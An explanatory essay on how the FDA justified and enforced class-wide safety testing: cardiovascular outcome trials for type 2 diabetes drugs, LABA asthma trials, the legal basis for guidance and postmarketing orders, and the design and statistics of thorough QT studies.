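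### Every new drug for type 2 diabetes

On 1 and 2 July 2008 the FDA asked its outside advisers on diabetes drugs whether a drug should need a long-term cardiovascular trial even if its phase 2 and phase 3 trials had shown no worrying heart signal. The agency already assumed that a drug with such a signal would need a long-term trial.

Several panel members disliked requiring a single large trial. Mary Parks, who directed the FDA division responsible for diabetes drugs, told reporters that the agency therefore changed the question during the meeting (FDA, *Transcript for Media Availability*, 2008). The final version allowed a company to run a long-term trial or provide "other equivalent evidence" that ruled out an unacceptable risk, which might be a set of ordinary trials that the company had planned from the start to combine. The panel voted 14 to 2 in favour, with no abstentions, according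 to FDAnews' *Diabetes Drugs Must Undergo Cardiac Safety Studies, Advisory Committee Says*.

Eric Holmboe, who voted yes, argued that the existing process could not rule out heart risk in a disease where heart trouble is so common, and that a harmful effect could make a drug's risks outweigh its benefits for a patient. The size of the trials supports his argument. Parks said that the FDA was then asking sponsors to give a new diabetes drug to at least 2,500 patients, about 1,500 of them for a year or more. Between 2 and 4 per cent of people with diabetes have a heart attack each year, so 1,500 typical patients would have only 30 to 60 heart attacks in a year.

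The regulator also could not count on finding the harm later. Gerald Dal Pan, who ran the FDA's drug surveillance office, told the same briefing that doctors' individual reports were useless for detecting it, because heart attacks are so common in people with diabetes. Studies of insurance records are better, but he thought they were more suited to confirming a link than to ruling one out.

Eric Felner, one of the two members who voted no, doubted that a two- to five-year trial could reveal the cardiovascular effects of treatment in a slowly progressing disease. He also feared that a long wait would deprive patients of better drugs, according to Healio's *FDA panel recommends expanded diabetes drug testing* (2012). These arguments partly conflict. If even five years is too short, the existing trials of a few months were far less able to reveal such effects, so his first argument supports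 requiring longer trials as much as it supports requiring none.

The evidence before the panel did not indicate which mechanisms were dangerous, so it gave no sound basis for testing some kinds of diabetes drug and not others. More patients died in the intensive group of the ACCORD trial, where 92 per cent had taken rosiglitazone, compared with 58 per cent in the standard group. The intensive group had also taken more insulin and more of two other types of drug. Nissen told the panel that he did not think anyone would ever work out what had caused the deaths. Goldfine (2008), a member of the panel, notes in *Assessing the Cardiovascular Safety of Diabetes Therapies* that there was no apparent harm to the heart from rosiglitazone itself in ACCORD. She adds that deaths and cardiovascular events did not change in ADVANCE, another large trial of lowering blood sugar.

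Members did not agree on one figure for an unacceptable risk, but most thought it reasonable to require an upper limit on the hazard ratio of between 1.2 and 1.4, according to the FDA's 2018 background document. The agency's December 2008 guidance set the limit at 1.3 for the final assessment and allowed a looser one before approval.

The FDA applied the guidance to all new drugs for type 2 diabetes, whether or not a drug had shown signs of heart risk. It left out type 1, although people with that disease also have a higher heart risk. They make no insulin and need it immediately to survive, so the agency thought that long-term cardiovascular trials might not be practical. People with type 2 can usually try several other treatments before insulin, so trials can compare those treatments and patients can use the results to choose among them. By October 2018 the FDA had approved 13 new non-insulin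 products under the policy.

The guidance also excluded drugs already on the market, which the FDA wrote it would deal with in a separate document. The panel had been divided about them. Some members wanted to concentrate on newer medicines and leave generics and other old drugs alone, while others thought existing trials might already be good enough to rule out harm for some products. Goldfine counted eight new classes of diabetes drug since 1995 and considered the long-term risks of many of them poorly understood. Doctors would soon have better heart data on new drugs than on those already on the market, because the guidance did not require companies selling the existing drugs to pay for similar trials.

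### Long-acting beta-agonists

In 2011 the FDA used a narrower boundary, this time for drugs already on sale. In asthma, the muscles around the airways tighten and the airway lining becomes inflamed. Long-acting beta-agonists relax the muscles for many hours, while inhaled corticosteroids treat the inflammation. A patient who takes only a long-acting beta-agonist may breathe more easily while the inflammation goes untreated.

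A large trial called SMART had suggested that these drugs might be more dangerous for African American patients, and the FDA's own pooled analysis pointed to extra hospital admissions among children, according to slides from the FDA. The agency had put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the drugs' labels. Nobody knew whether the danger remained when patients also took a corticosteroid, as most doctors would advise. In 2010 an advisory panel voted that randomised trials would be the best way to find out, according to BioCentury's *FDA requiring LABA safety trials* (2011), and in April 2011 the agency ordered four companies to run them.

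FDA (2011) specified five randomised, double-blind trials, each comparing a beta-agonist plus a corticosteroid with the corticosteroid alone. Four were to enrol 11,700 patients each, aged 12 and over, and the fifth was for children. Every company had to test its own product, and The Hospitalist's *FDA Requires Postsafety Trials for Long-Acting Beta-Agonists* lists separate trials for Symbicort, Advair Diskus and Dulera. The trials were to start in 2011 and report in 2017.

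Four trials finished, with 41,297 patients in total. Three of the companies, GlaxoSmithKline, Merck and AstraZeneca, ran them for 26 weeks each, according to HCPLive's *FDA Removes Boxed Warning for ICS/LABA Asthma Therapies*. In December 2017 the FDA announced that patients on the combination had not had significantly more serious asthma-related problems than patients on the corticosteroid alone, and removed the boxed warning about asthma deaths from products that contain both drugs. It kept the warning on products that contain only a beta-agonist, as HealthDay's *FDA removes boxed warning from certain asthma medications* (2017) reports. A combined analysis of the trials in adults and adolescents, published in 2018, reached the same conclusion about the combination. The trials were easy to combine because the companies had all made the same comparison in trials of the same size.

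The finding is more reassuring about serious attacks in general than about deaths. Roughly 20,000 patients took the combination for half a year, so even if none had died of asthma, the risk of an asthma death could still have been about 1 in 7,000 over six months.

Grouping the drugs by mechanism made sense in this case because the suspected harm came from their shared action on the airway muscles. The companies also stood to gain from testing. A warning about deaths discourages doctors and patients, and no company could get it removed by pointing to the absence of complaints about its own product.

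### The objection from companies with clean data

A sponsor whose drug has shown no sign of harm can fairly object to paying for trials prompted by harms from other companies' drugs. HealthDay (2008) reported after the July vote that the new trials could add years and millions of dollars to the development of a diabetes drug. Patients also suffer if a useful medicine arrives late or a company abandons it.

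The usual reply is that a clean record from small, short trials means very little, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose a drug raises the rate of heart attacks and strokes by 50 per cent, and its trials record 40 events in two equal groups, as many as in the saxagliptin application. The excess would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. With 18 events, as in the alogliptin application, it would be significant about 13 per cent of the time. A regulator who believed beforehand that one in ten new diabetes drugs was this dangerous should, after a clean result, lower the estimated chance for this drug from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent with 40 events, and only to about 9 per cent with 18.

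A regulator could set a lower bar for what counts as a signal. If any estimated hazard ratio above 1.3 triggered a full trial, a decision based on 40 events would miss about a third of the dangerous drugs. It would also flag a fifth of the harmless ones, so some companies with safe drugs would still have to pay for full trials.

A rule that applied only after a signal would also reward companies for not looking for one. An FDA official said at the July briefing that after a trial of perhaps 12 weeks, many patients in the comparison group would switch to the new drug, which ended the comparison. A careful sponsor that kept the groups apart for 18 months and checked every suspected heart attack would be more likely to find a signal, real or false, and so have to run an expensive trial. Requiring every company to run the trial removes the advantage of collecting data carelessly.

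Goldfine raised an ethical problem with collecting enough events before approval. The quickest way is to enrol people who have recently had a heart attack or heart surgery, but they are the patients least able to withstand a harmful drug. She thought it might be wrong to study them early unless laboratory evidence suggested that the drug would help their hearts. This is a good argument against hurrying such a trial, but a much weaker one against ever running it, because doctors will prescribe the drug to these patients once it is on sale.

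John Jenkins, who headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said that the agency accepts more uncertainty about risk when a drug offers a large advantage over existing treatment. That seems the right response to the worry about delay. Diabetes patients in 2008 already had many drugs, so most of them lost little by waiting for one more, whereas patients with a fatal disease would lose much more by waiting for its first treatment.

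The reply about weak data explains why a clean record should hardly change a regulator's opinion of a drug, but not what that opinion should have been to begin with. If one new diabetes drug in ten were dangerous, testing all of them would be easy to defend. The same clean record would be just as uninformative if the rate were one in a thousand, but the trials would mostly be a waste. In 2008 the FDA's advisers had rosiglitazone and muraglitazar fresh in their minds and reasonably feared a rate closer to one in ten. Ten years later, after eight large trials had found no excess risk, the FDA put the question to another panel, and the majority for testing every drug had shrunk to 10 to 9, according to AJMC's *After FDA Panel Vote, Some See Next Generation of Cardiovascular Safety Trials*.

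## Making the requirement binding

On the first page of its December 2008 guidance on diabetes drugs, the FDA wrote that the document "does not operate to bind FDA or the public". It phrased most of its instructions to sponsors with "should", which it explained marks a recommendation. A company could have ignored the document without breaking any law. Sponsors followed it anyway, even using independent committees to judge each suspected heart attack, because they needed the FDA's approval and Congress had given the agency broad discretion to decide which safety tests are good enough.

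### The power to refuse approval

Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 355(d)) requires the FDA to refuse an application to sell a new drug if the sponsor has not carried out "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. The FDA must also refuse if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if it has too little information to tell.

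The sponsor therefore has to prove safety, and the FDA can refuse a drug without evidence that it does harm. In 2008 the agency could reason that heart disease kills most people with diabetes, that a trial counting heart attacks is a reasonably applicable method, and that an application with 18 events did not include adequate tests for the risk. In its guidance, the FDA told companies in advance that it would probably reason this way.

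A sponsor can contest a refusal, but the process is slow. The FDA must first offer a hearing. Once it issues a formal order, the sponsor has 60 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. Meanwhile the drug stays off the market and its patents get closer to expiring. In *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (The Regulatory Review, July 2025), the law professor Erika Lietzan wrote that no applicant for a new drug had ever won a court reversal of a refusal. In August 2025 an appeals court set one aside, in a case where the FDA had denied Vanda Pharmaceuticals a hearing on a new use for its sleep drug. Most sponsors are still better off running the trial than suing.

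The FDA has less leverage over a drug already on sale. To withdraw an approval, the agency must itself find that the evidence shows the drug is unsafe or no longer shows it is safe, and must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. This is one reason both class-wide policies applied mainly to new drugs. The FDA could require the thorough QT study using only its power to refuse approval, because a sponsor can finish the study before applying.

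### Ordering a trial after approval

A trial that can exclude a hazard ratio of 1.3 takes years, so requiring a finished one before every approval would have kept patients waiting for drugs that mostly turned out to be safe for the heart. Until 2007, however, the FDA usually could not approve a drug and then force its sponsor to run a safety trial. According to the agency's *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2011), it could require later studies in only three situations: when it had approved a drug early on limited evidence of benefit, when it had let a sponsor postpone studies in children, and when it had approved a drug on animal evidence because human trials were impossible. Otherwise, it depended on what the sponsor agreed to do.

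Congress changed this in September 2007 by adding section 505(o)(3) to the Act. Less than 15 months later, the FDA used the new power in its diabetes policy. A sponsor could win approval by excluding a hazard ratio of 1.8, but then had to exclude 1.3 in what the FDA called "a required postmarketing safety trial", a phrase whose footnote cites the new section. Without that power, the FDA would have had to choose between delaying every drug and relying on companies' promises.

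Congress allowed the FDA to order a study of a drug to assess a known serious risk, to assess signals of a serious risk, or to identify an unexpected serious risk when the available data indicate that there may be one. The agency may base the order on any scientific data it considers appropriate, including "information regarding chemically-related or pharmacologically-related drugs". Harm from one company's product can therefore help to justify an order to another company.

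The FDA must choose the least demanding method that will answer the question. It can order a study, such as an analysis of medical records or a laboratory experiment, only if it finds that doctors' reports and its own monitoring of health data will not be enough. It can order a clinical trial, in which investigators decide who receives the drug, only if it finds that one of these studies will not be enough either. An official at least as senior as those who approve drugs must make the decision.

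If the drug is already approved, the FDA also needs new safety information. The agency interprets this condition broadly, so new information about how often a known harm occurs can count. It cannot use the power for generic drugs or medicines sold without a prescription. It therefore could not have used this section to order generic manufacturers to run heart trials of the old diabetes drugs, even if it had wanted them.

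The FDA can order a trial without the sponsor's consent. It maintains that it can specify how the sponsor must run the trial and in which patients, and it gives a thorough QT study as an example of a trial it could order. The sponsor must agree on a timetable, report on progress and meet its deadlines. It can appeal the order through the agency's internal dispute process.

A company that misses its dates without good cause, as the FDA defines it, faces fines of up to $250,000 per violation. If the violation continues after a warning, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million per period and $10 million in total. A single violation would take about a year to reach that limit, and $10 million is small compared with the cost of a trial with thousands of patients. The more serious penalty is a ban on selling the drug. The FDA would hesitate to ban a medicine that many patients depend on,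 but a company can't rule out a ban.

### The letter to each diabetes company

The standard wording that Chong showed in 2018 follows the structure of section 505(o)(3). In it, the FDA cites signals from "some medications", states that the data have not definitively excluded the same risk for the new product, and records its decision that only a clinical trial would be sufficient. Congress requires that finding before the FDA can order a trial.

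The statement about the product itself adds little to the justification, since no sponsor can definitively exclude a rare or modest risk before approval. If failing to exclude such a risk were enough, the FDA could order almost any trial of almost any drug. The justification therefore rests on the signals from other medicines, some of which were only distantly related to the drugs the FDA wanted to test. Rosiglitazone and muraglitazar act on the same family of receptors. Saxagliptin treats the same disease and was evaluated with the same surrogate endpoint, but it blocks an enzyme called DPP-4 and differs from them in both chemistry and mechanism.

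A sponsor could have argued that the purposes in the statute all concern risks of the drug in question, and that a signal from rosiglitazone is not obviously a signal about saxagliptin. The FDA addressed this by writing that the trial would assess a signal "with antidiabetic medications, including" the new product. It could also have reasonably answered that Congress named related drugs only as an example of the data the agency may use, and that Congress allowed trials to look for an unexpected risk when data merely indicate the potential for one. The FDA's reading is probably the better one, but it stretches the words of the statute. A company that had just won approval had little reason to challenge it in court, especially since doctors would want the results anyway.

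### How E14 became policy in each region

The ICH can only recommend guidelines, so E14 took effect in each jurisdiction only when the regulator there adopted it. Experts from regulators and industry draft a guideline together and must reach consensus before the ICH endorses the final text, a stage called Step 4. E14 reached Step 4 in May 2005, a little over two years after the concept paper.

| Region | Adoption of E14 |
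|---|---|
| United States | October 2005 |
| European Union | In effect from November 2005 |
| Japan | October 2009, for use from November 2010 |

From 2005, a company that wanted to sell its drug in all three regions had to meet the American and European expectations, so Japan's delay probably mattered most for drugs developed only for Japan.

Regulators that adopted the same guideline still disagreed about what the test results meant. *Clinical evaluation of QT/QTc prolongation and proarrhythmic potential for nonantiarrhythmic drugs* (2006), a commentary on the new guideline, reported that officials in the major regions differed over how much laboratory tests should influence later human testing, and over how much a negative thorough QT study reassures anyone about the risk of arrhythmia in patients. Two regulators could reach different decisions about a drug from the same study data.

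Joint drafting can make companies more willing to accept a requirement. They had been hostile to the European Union's 1997 paper on QT effects, but their own experts helped to write E14. Joint drafting is also slower, and it gives the industry some influence over the tests it must pass. The ICH concedes in the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) that its process works best once the science is more or less clear and is poorly suited to validating new technology. It has kept the guideline current mainly by publishing questions and answers, first in June 2008 and most recently in August 2026. The FDA issued the latest set as its own guidance in October 2026.

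The FDA also prints a disclaimer on these guidance documents. In *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022), it went further than usual and wrote that the contents "do not have the force and effect of law". A sponsor that skipped all investigation of the QT interval on that basis would still have to persuade the FDA that it had tested safety adequately.

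### Guidance, regulation or separate orders

The FDA could instead have imposed either policy through a regulation, which is a binding rule. An agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before it can issue one. The FDA could also have written to individual companies without announcing a general policy.

| | Guidance | Formal regulation | Separate orders |
|---|---|---|---|
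| Speed | Months to a few years | Often years | Within the review of one drug |
| Consultation | Public comments, sometimes only afterwards | Public comments beforehand | Discussion with the sponsor |
| Flexibility | Sponsor may propose another method | Same terms for everyone until the agency amends the rule | Terms can suit the drug |
| Court challenge | Difficult until the FDA applies it to a product | Companies can attack the rule itself | Sponsor can contest its own order |

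The FDA published its 2008 guidance less than six months after the advisers' vote. An earlier regulation on diabetes drugs took much longer. The rule that put a special warning about cardiovascular deaths on all sulfonylureas dates from 1984, 14 years after the trial that prompted it, and doctors who disputed the trial had fought the warning in court. Regulations can be quick when few people object. The FDA proposed its rules on guidance in February 2000 and completed them that September, after 18 mostly supportive comments (Federal Register, 2000). A rule obliging every diabetes company to run a large trial would have met far more resistance, and dropping the requirement in 2020 would have taken another round of rulemaking.

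Those rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), were still in force in August 2026. For guidance on complex or controversial matters, the FDA must publish a draft, invite comments and consider them before it issues a final version. Every guidance document must prominently state that it is not binding. Staff may not use words such as "must" or "required" except to describe an existing legal duty, so the FDA could describe a trial as required in the 2008 document only by citing the 2007 law. The FDA also may not use speeches or letters to individual firms to introduce a new expectation to the whole industry, so it could not properly have started a class-wide policy through separate orders alone.

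As an exception to the comment procedure, the FDA may put guidance into effect at once and take comments later if it decides that earlier participation is not feasible or appropriate. It issued the diabetes guidance as a final document "for immediate implementation" so that sponsors with trials under way would take account of it. The industry had some warning, because the advisers had discussed possible limits in public that July, but nobody outside the agency had the usual chance to comment on the document, including the 1.8 margin, before it took effect.

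### The case against regulating by guidance

Critics object that guidance binds companies in practice while the FDA denies that it binds them in law. The rules on guidance contribute to this practical effect. A company may propose another method, but FDA staff need good reason and a supervisor's agreement to depart from guidance. A reviewer therefore has to justify accepting a substitute to a superior, but not insisting on the recommended test. Vanda complained in its *Open Letter* that after months of discussion the FDA still treated a recommended animal study as a binding requirement for its drug tradipitant. Vanda was in a dispute with the agency at the time, but its complaint fits the incentives that the rules create.

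The FDA has a good answer on fairness between companies. If each reviewer could set aside the recommended test at will, two sponsors with similar drugs might face very different costs, and the company with better connections would probably do better. Vanda's case also shows that a sponsor can sometimes win the argument, though a small company has to be unusually stubborn to get that far. The Pharma Letter's *US regulator lifts dosing cap on tradipitant studies for motion sickness* (2025) reports that in December 2025, after a formal dispute and a fresh review by senior staff, the FDA lifted a 90-dose limit in Vanda's study of tradipitant for motion sickness. The agency accepted that motion sickness comes and goes and is not chronic, so it no longer asked for a six-month study in dogs.

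Another objection is that an agency can avoid court review, because courts will rarely consider a document that has no legal effect. A company could sue after the FDA refuses its drug, but by then it may have spent years on the drug. Most companies comply earlier, so courts seldom review the policy. This is the strongest argument for making a class-wide requirement by regulation, because companies could then challenge the reasoning before anyone had paid for a trial.

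Banning such guidance may not help sponsors. The FDA would still have a duty under section 505(d) to refuse drugs that had not been adequately tested, and companies would learn what it considered adequate through repeated refusals. Lietzan similarly thinks that agencies undermine the rule of law when they set policy through individual decisions, because outsiders must piece the rules together from whatever becomes public. Her criticism applies to the FDA's product-by-product orders, but every company could at least learn what to expect from the published guidance behind the diabetes orders.

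### What the courts have said

Vanda was testing tradipitant for gastroparesis, a chronic disorder that causes nausea and vomiting, and wanted to extend a four-week trial by a year. The FDA wanted a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal first. In December 2018 it blocked human testing beyond three months and wrote in a letter that such animal studies "are required" under an ICH guidance. According to FindLaw's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, the company sued in February 2019, and just over a week later the FDA asked the judge to send the case back to the agency so that it could explain itself properly.

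The FDA then gave two reasons that did not depend on the guidance. Three-month studies in dogs had already shown signs of toxicity, and research on other drugs had found that longer animal studies reveal harms that shorter ones miss. After hearing argument in December 2019, the judge ruled for the agency, finding that the guidance was a statement of policy and that the FDA had not relied on it as a binding rule. The judge noted that an agency applying such a policy to a particular company must be ready to defend its decision as if the policy did not exist.

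That principle allows a class-wide test but requires the regulator to justify it separately for each product. For a drug with no safety signal of its own, the FDA could offer only general reasons, such as the small number of heart attacks in ordinary diabetes trials. The Vanda ruling does not settle whether general reasons are enough, because the judge who found the FDA's decision reasonable cited toxicity already seen with tradipitant itself as well as with similar drugs. The ruling is also a trial court decision, so other judges need not follow it.

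The Supreme Court considered a related question about electronic cigarettes, whose manufacturers argued that the FDA had refused their applications after changing its position on what evidence it wanted. In April 2025 all nine justices held that a lower court had been wrong to overturn the refusals (SCOTUSblog, *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, 2025). Lietzan reads the decision as confirming that agencies may generally develop standards through individual decisions as well as through regulations. *Regulation by Adjudication*, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against the practice, stresses that the Court declined to say whether the FDA should have used formal rulemaking here. The two accounts are compatible, because the Court could restate the general principle without deciding how it applied to the tobacco law.

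The larger change came in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that, under this doctrine, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the court would have read the statute differently. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

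The ruling leaves agencies discretion where Congress has granted it. According to Salata Institute (2025), a research centre at Harvard, Congress may let an agency define a term, fill in the details of a scheme, or act flexibly within broad limits. The Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that signal such flexibility, in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes. Section 505(d) refers to "adequate" tests by methods "reasonably applicable", and section 505(o)(3) lets the FDA rely on data it deems "appropriate". A judge would probably still leave the FDA to decide whether a heart trial is a reasonable way to test a diabetes drug, because that is mostly a scientific judgment and *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of statutes.

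The FDA is more open to legal challenge over the purposes for which it may order a trial after approval. Congress let the agency choose the data, but did not give it the power to define a signal. Under the old doctrine, a court could have accepted the FDA's view that signals from some diabetes drugs were signals about all of them because the view was reasonable. If a company challenged such an order now, the judge would decide independently what "signals of serious risk related to the use of the drug" means. The FDA could fall back on its power to look for unexpected risks, and would probably win. Its position would be stronger still if it had evidence of a closer link between the new drug and the harmful ones than the disease they treat.

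## Testing drugs for QT prolongation

For torsade, the "adequate tests" that the FDA can demand came to mean one fairly small trial, the thorough QT study, which looks for a very small effect. A sponsor must be able to detect a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds in an interval of about 400, little more than 1 per cent. A person's QT interval varies by more than that in an ordinary day, depending on meals, posture, activity and the hour. Most features of the study are meant to keep this variation from hiding a drug's effect or being mistaken for one.

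The ICH intended the study only to find out whether a drug delays the heart's recovery enough to deserve closer attention in later trials. It stated in E14 that a positive result does not mean the drug causes arrhythmias.

### Running the study

The sponsor usually waits until its first human trials have shown how much of the drug people tolerate and how quickly they clear it. It then recruits healthy volunteers. The ICH suggests excluding anyone with a QTc repeatedly above 450 milliseconds, heart failure, low potassium or a family history of inherited QT prolongation, and anyone taking another drug that lengthens the QT interval. *Should you run a dedicated TQT study* describes the conventional design, which has four arms.

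| Treatment | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Normal dose | Measures the effect most patients will experience |
| Dose well above normal | Imitates patients whose blood levels rise because of illness or an interacting drug |
| Placebo | Measures how QTc changes over the day without the drug |
| Moxifloxacin, 400 mg | Checks that the study can detect a small effect |

The test includes a high dose because drugs like terfenadine became dangerous mainly at raised blood levels. If volunteers cannot tolerate a high dose, the sponsor can raise the blood level by giving the drug with a medicine that blocks the drug's breakdown.

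The positive control is usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that reliably lengthens the QT interval, usually by 10 to 14 milliseconds at its peak. A study could find no effect from a new drug because the readers marked the end of the QT interval carelessly, or because the staff took no tracings when the effect was greatest. If the same study also fails to detect moxifloxacin's effect, its finding of no effect for the new drug can't be trusted. The FDA wants the lower limit of the confidence interval for moxifloxacin's effect to be above zero, along with evidence that the study could have detected an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A lower limit above 5 milliseconds provides that evidence. If moxifloxacin's peak effect is so large that detecting it says little about whether the study could detect a small one, reviewers can look at the hours when its effect is smaller.

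In a crossover study, every volunteer takes all four treatments in random order, with enough time between them for each drug to clear. Comparing each volunteer's results with their own removes the differences between individuals, so the study needs fewer volunteers. A drug that stays in the body for weeks would make the gaps impractically long, so its sponsor assigns each treatment to a separate group instead.

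Staff record heart tracings throughout the dosing period, making sure to cover the time when the drug's concentration peaks. At each planned time they take about three tracings within a few minutes and average them. A few trained readers at a central laboratory then measure the intervals without knowing the volunteer's identity, the treatment or the time of the tracing.

### From heart tracings to one number

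The analysts first correct each QT interval for heart rate, usually with Fridericia's formula:

QTcF = QT / ∛RR

RR is the time in seconds between successive heartbeats. At 60 beats a minute, RR is 1 and the correction leaves QT unchanged. At 100 beats a minute, RR is 0.6, so a measured QT of 340 milliseconds becomes 340 / 0.843, or about 403 milliseconds.

An older formula, Bazett's, uses the square root of RR and would give 439 for the same tracing. It overcorrects at high heart rates, so a drug that only speeds up the heart can appear to lengthen QTc. In 2005 the ICH wanted sponsors to submit results from both formulas. By 2022 the FDA considered Bazett's clearly inferior for adults and no longer expected it in every application.

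The analysts then calculate how much each volunteer's QTc changed from its pre-treatment value, and compare the change on the drug with the change on placebo at the same time after dosing. The table uses invented averages, in milliseconds.

| Hours after dose | Change on drug | Change on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +5 | +1 | +4 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 8 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

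At four hours, QTc was below its starting value on both treatments, perhaps because everyone had just eaten lunch, but it was 2 milliseconds longer on the drug than on placebo. The main result is the largest difference at any one time, here 4 milliseconds at two hours. Pharmacologists write this change, adjusted for both the starting value and placebo, as ΔΔQTc.

### The 10-millisecond limit

The study is negative if the upper limit of the one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for the largest time-matched effect is below 10 milliseconds. The interval is one-sided because regulators worry only about underestimating the effect, so the whole 5 per cent chance of error is placed on that side. The upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 times its standard error, which measures how much the estimate is likely to vary by chance.

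Suppose the largest effect in a study is 4 milliseconds, with a standard error of 2. The upper limit is 4 + 1.645 × 2 = 7.3 milliseconds, so the study is negative. If the largest effect is 7 milliseconds with the same standard error, the upper limit is 10.3 and the study is positive, even though the estimate itself is below 10.

The ICH based these numbers on experience with drugs already on the market. Torsade appeared to occur only with drugs that lengthened the average QTc by more than about 5 milliseconds. The evidence was inconclusive for drugs that lengthened it by 5 to 20 milliseconds, though some of them had caused arrhythmias, and arrhythmias were substantially more likely above 20. The ICH therefore wanted reasonable assurance that a drug's true average effect was no greater than about 5 milliseconds, and judged that an upper limit below 10 would provide it. It said it did not know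 whether drugs below 5 carry no risk or a risk too small to detect.

Ji and colleagues give another reason for such a low limit. A drug that lengthens the QT interval by an average of 10 milliseconds in healthy volunteers, which they do not regard as dangerous, could lengthen it much more in patients with heart disease and a higher level of the drug in their blood.

The rule is looser than the ICH's aim of about 5 milliseconds. A drug that truly adds 7 milliseconds would pass 44 per cent of the time if the standard error were 2 and the analysts looked only at the hour of greatest effect. A drug can also pass with a higher estimate in a large study than in a small one, because the standard error is smaller. With a standard error of 1, an estimate of 8.3 has an upper limit of 9.9, so the drug would pass. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, has dealt with this by also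 setting a limit on the estimate. According to its *Clinical efficacy and safety*, it is concerned if the estimate exceeds 5 milliseconds or the upper limit exceeds 10.

Averages can hide a few people who react strongly, so sponsors also count individuals. The ICH suggests reporting how many people had a QTc above 450, 480 and 500 milliseconds, and how many had a rise of more than 30 or 60 milliseconds.

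### After a positive result

After a negative study, the sponsor's later trials almost always need only the heart tracings that are routine for that type of medicine. After a positive one, the sponsor almost always has to collect many more tracings from patients, timed to the drug's peak effect and covering the full range of doses. The ICH is particularly interested in women, people under 16 or over 65, and patients with heart failure, low potassium or a reduced ability to clear the drug. Investigators commonly consider stopping treatment for anyone whose QTc exceeds 500 milliseconds or rises by more than 60 milliseconds.

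The extra work depends on the size of the effect and the blood level at which it appears. If the interval lengthens only at blood levels far above any that patients will reach, the FDA may not ask for intensive monitoring.

If regulators approve the drug, its label would normally describe the study, warn of the risk, list the conditions that increase it and advise against taking the drug with others that lengthen the QT interval. Regulators can refuse a drug with a substantial effect, especially if patients already have a good alternative. The ICH cautions that a warning may not be enough if doctors are unlikely to follow it, as happened with cisapride.

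### How well QTc predicts torsade

Nearly all drugs that cause torsade lengthen the QT interval, but many drugs that lengthen it rarely cause torsade. Lester (2021), in *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations*, calls QT studies highly sensitive but not very specific, and says they predict arrhythmia only modestly well. Lester works for Celerion, a company that runs drug trials, but the ICH had already accepted in E14 that QT prolongation is an imperfect predictor of arrhythmia.

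Amiodarone, a treatment for irregular heart rhythms, is the best-known exception. It blocks the hERG channel and lengthens the QT interval considerably, yet torsade is uncommon in patients who take it. Lester also mentions that tests of the channel alone can miss risky drugs. Arsenic trioxide, a leukaemia treatment, and pentamidine, an anti-infective, do not directly block hERG, but they lengthen QTc and can lead to dangerous arrhythmias.

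Tests of the hERG channel can be misleading, as with verapamil, a blood pressure drug. *A Conceptual Translational Bench-to-Bedside Cardiac Safety Framework* (Sips, Bisotti and colleagues, 2026) gives, for several drugs, the concentration that blocks half the hERG channels in the laboratory and the peak concentration of free drug in patients' blood. If blockade follows the simplest binding formula, the share of channels blocked is the blood concentration divided by the sum of the two concentrations.

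| Drug | Free drug in blood (nM) | Blocks half the channels at (nM) | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verapamil | 60 | 214 | 22% |
| Dofetilide | 1.2 | 7 | 15% |
| Cisapride | 1.25 | 18 | 6% |
| Terfenadine | 0.225 | 165 | 0.1% |

By this calculation, verapamil blocks more of the channels than cisapride, which left the market because of torsade, or dofetilide, a heart rhythm drug that lengthens QTc by more than 10 milliseconds at ordinary doses. But verapamil has no clinically relevant effect on QTc. Laboratory values vary, and Sips and colleagues also use one for verapamil that would lower the share of channels it blocks to about 11 per cent, which is still more than cisapride's. Terfenadine's tiny share is consistent with its history.

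Verapamil is safer because it blocks calcium channels as well as hERG. Calcium flowing into a heart cell delays recovery, and when hERG blockade has already slowed recovery, the calcium current can set off the early beats that lead to torsade. A drug that blocks both channels can largely cancel its own effect on recovery. In simulated cells, Sips and colleagues found that verapamil shortened recovery while dofetilide lengthened it.

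In 2013 a collaboration of public bodies and companies launched the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to measure this balance of currents. Its scientists test a drug on several channels, including calcium and sodium channels, and feed the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. They also test the drug on heart muscle cells grown from stem cells. In people, they measure the early part of the recovery phase separately because calcium and late sodium currents mainly affect that part.

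Sips and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model with seven currents correctly sorted 106 of 109 known drugs by torsade risk. That is a strong result, but sorting drugs whose risks are known is easier than judging a new one. Several of the team work for the company that hosts the modelling software, and their own demonstration covers only two drugs. Regulators have adopted parts of the CiPA approach in their laboratory guidance, but they still judge a new drug mainly by its effect on QTc.

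### The trouble with testing every time point

The standard analysis of a thorough QT study has a statistical flaw that harms sponsors of fairly safe drugs. The upper confidence limit must be below 10 milliseconds at every time point, a requirement that statisticians call an intersection-union test. This protects patients well, because a harmful drug cannot pass by meeting the limit at only most time points. But each extra time point makes it more likely that a fairly safe drug will fail because of a random high reading.

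Suppose, hypothetically, that a drug truly adds 4 milliseconds at each of ten time points, and that each estimate has a standard error of 2 milliseconds. The drug would pass at any one time point 91 per cent of the time, but if the errors were independent, it would pass at all ten only 40 per cent of the time. In a real study, the same volunteers supply all the readings, so the errors are partly shared and the chance of passing all ten falls less, though still considerably.

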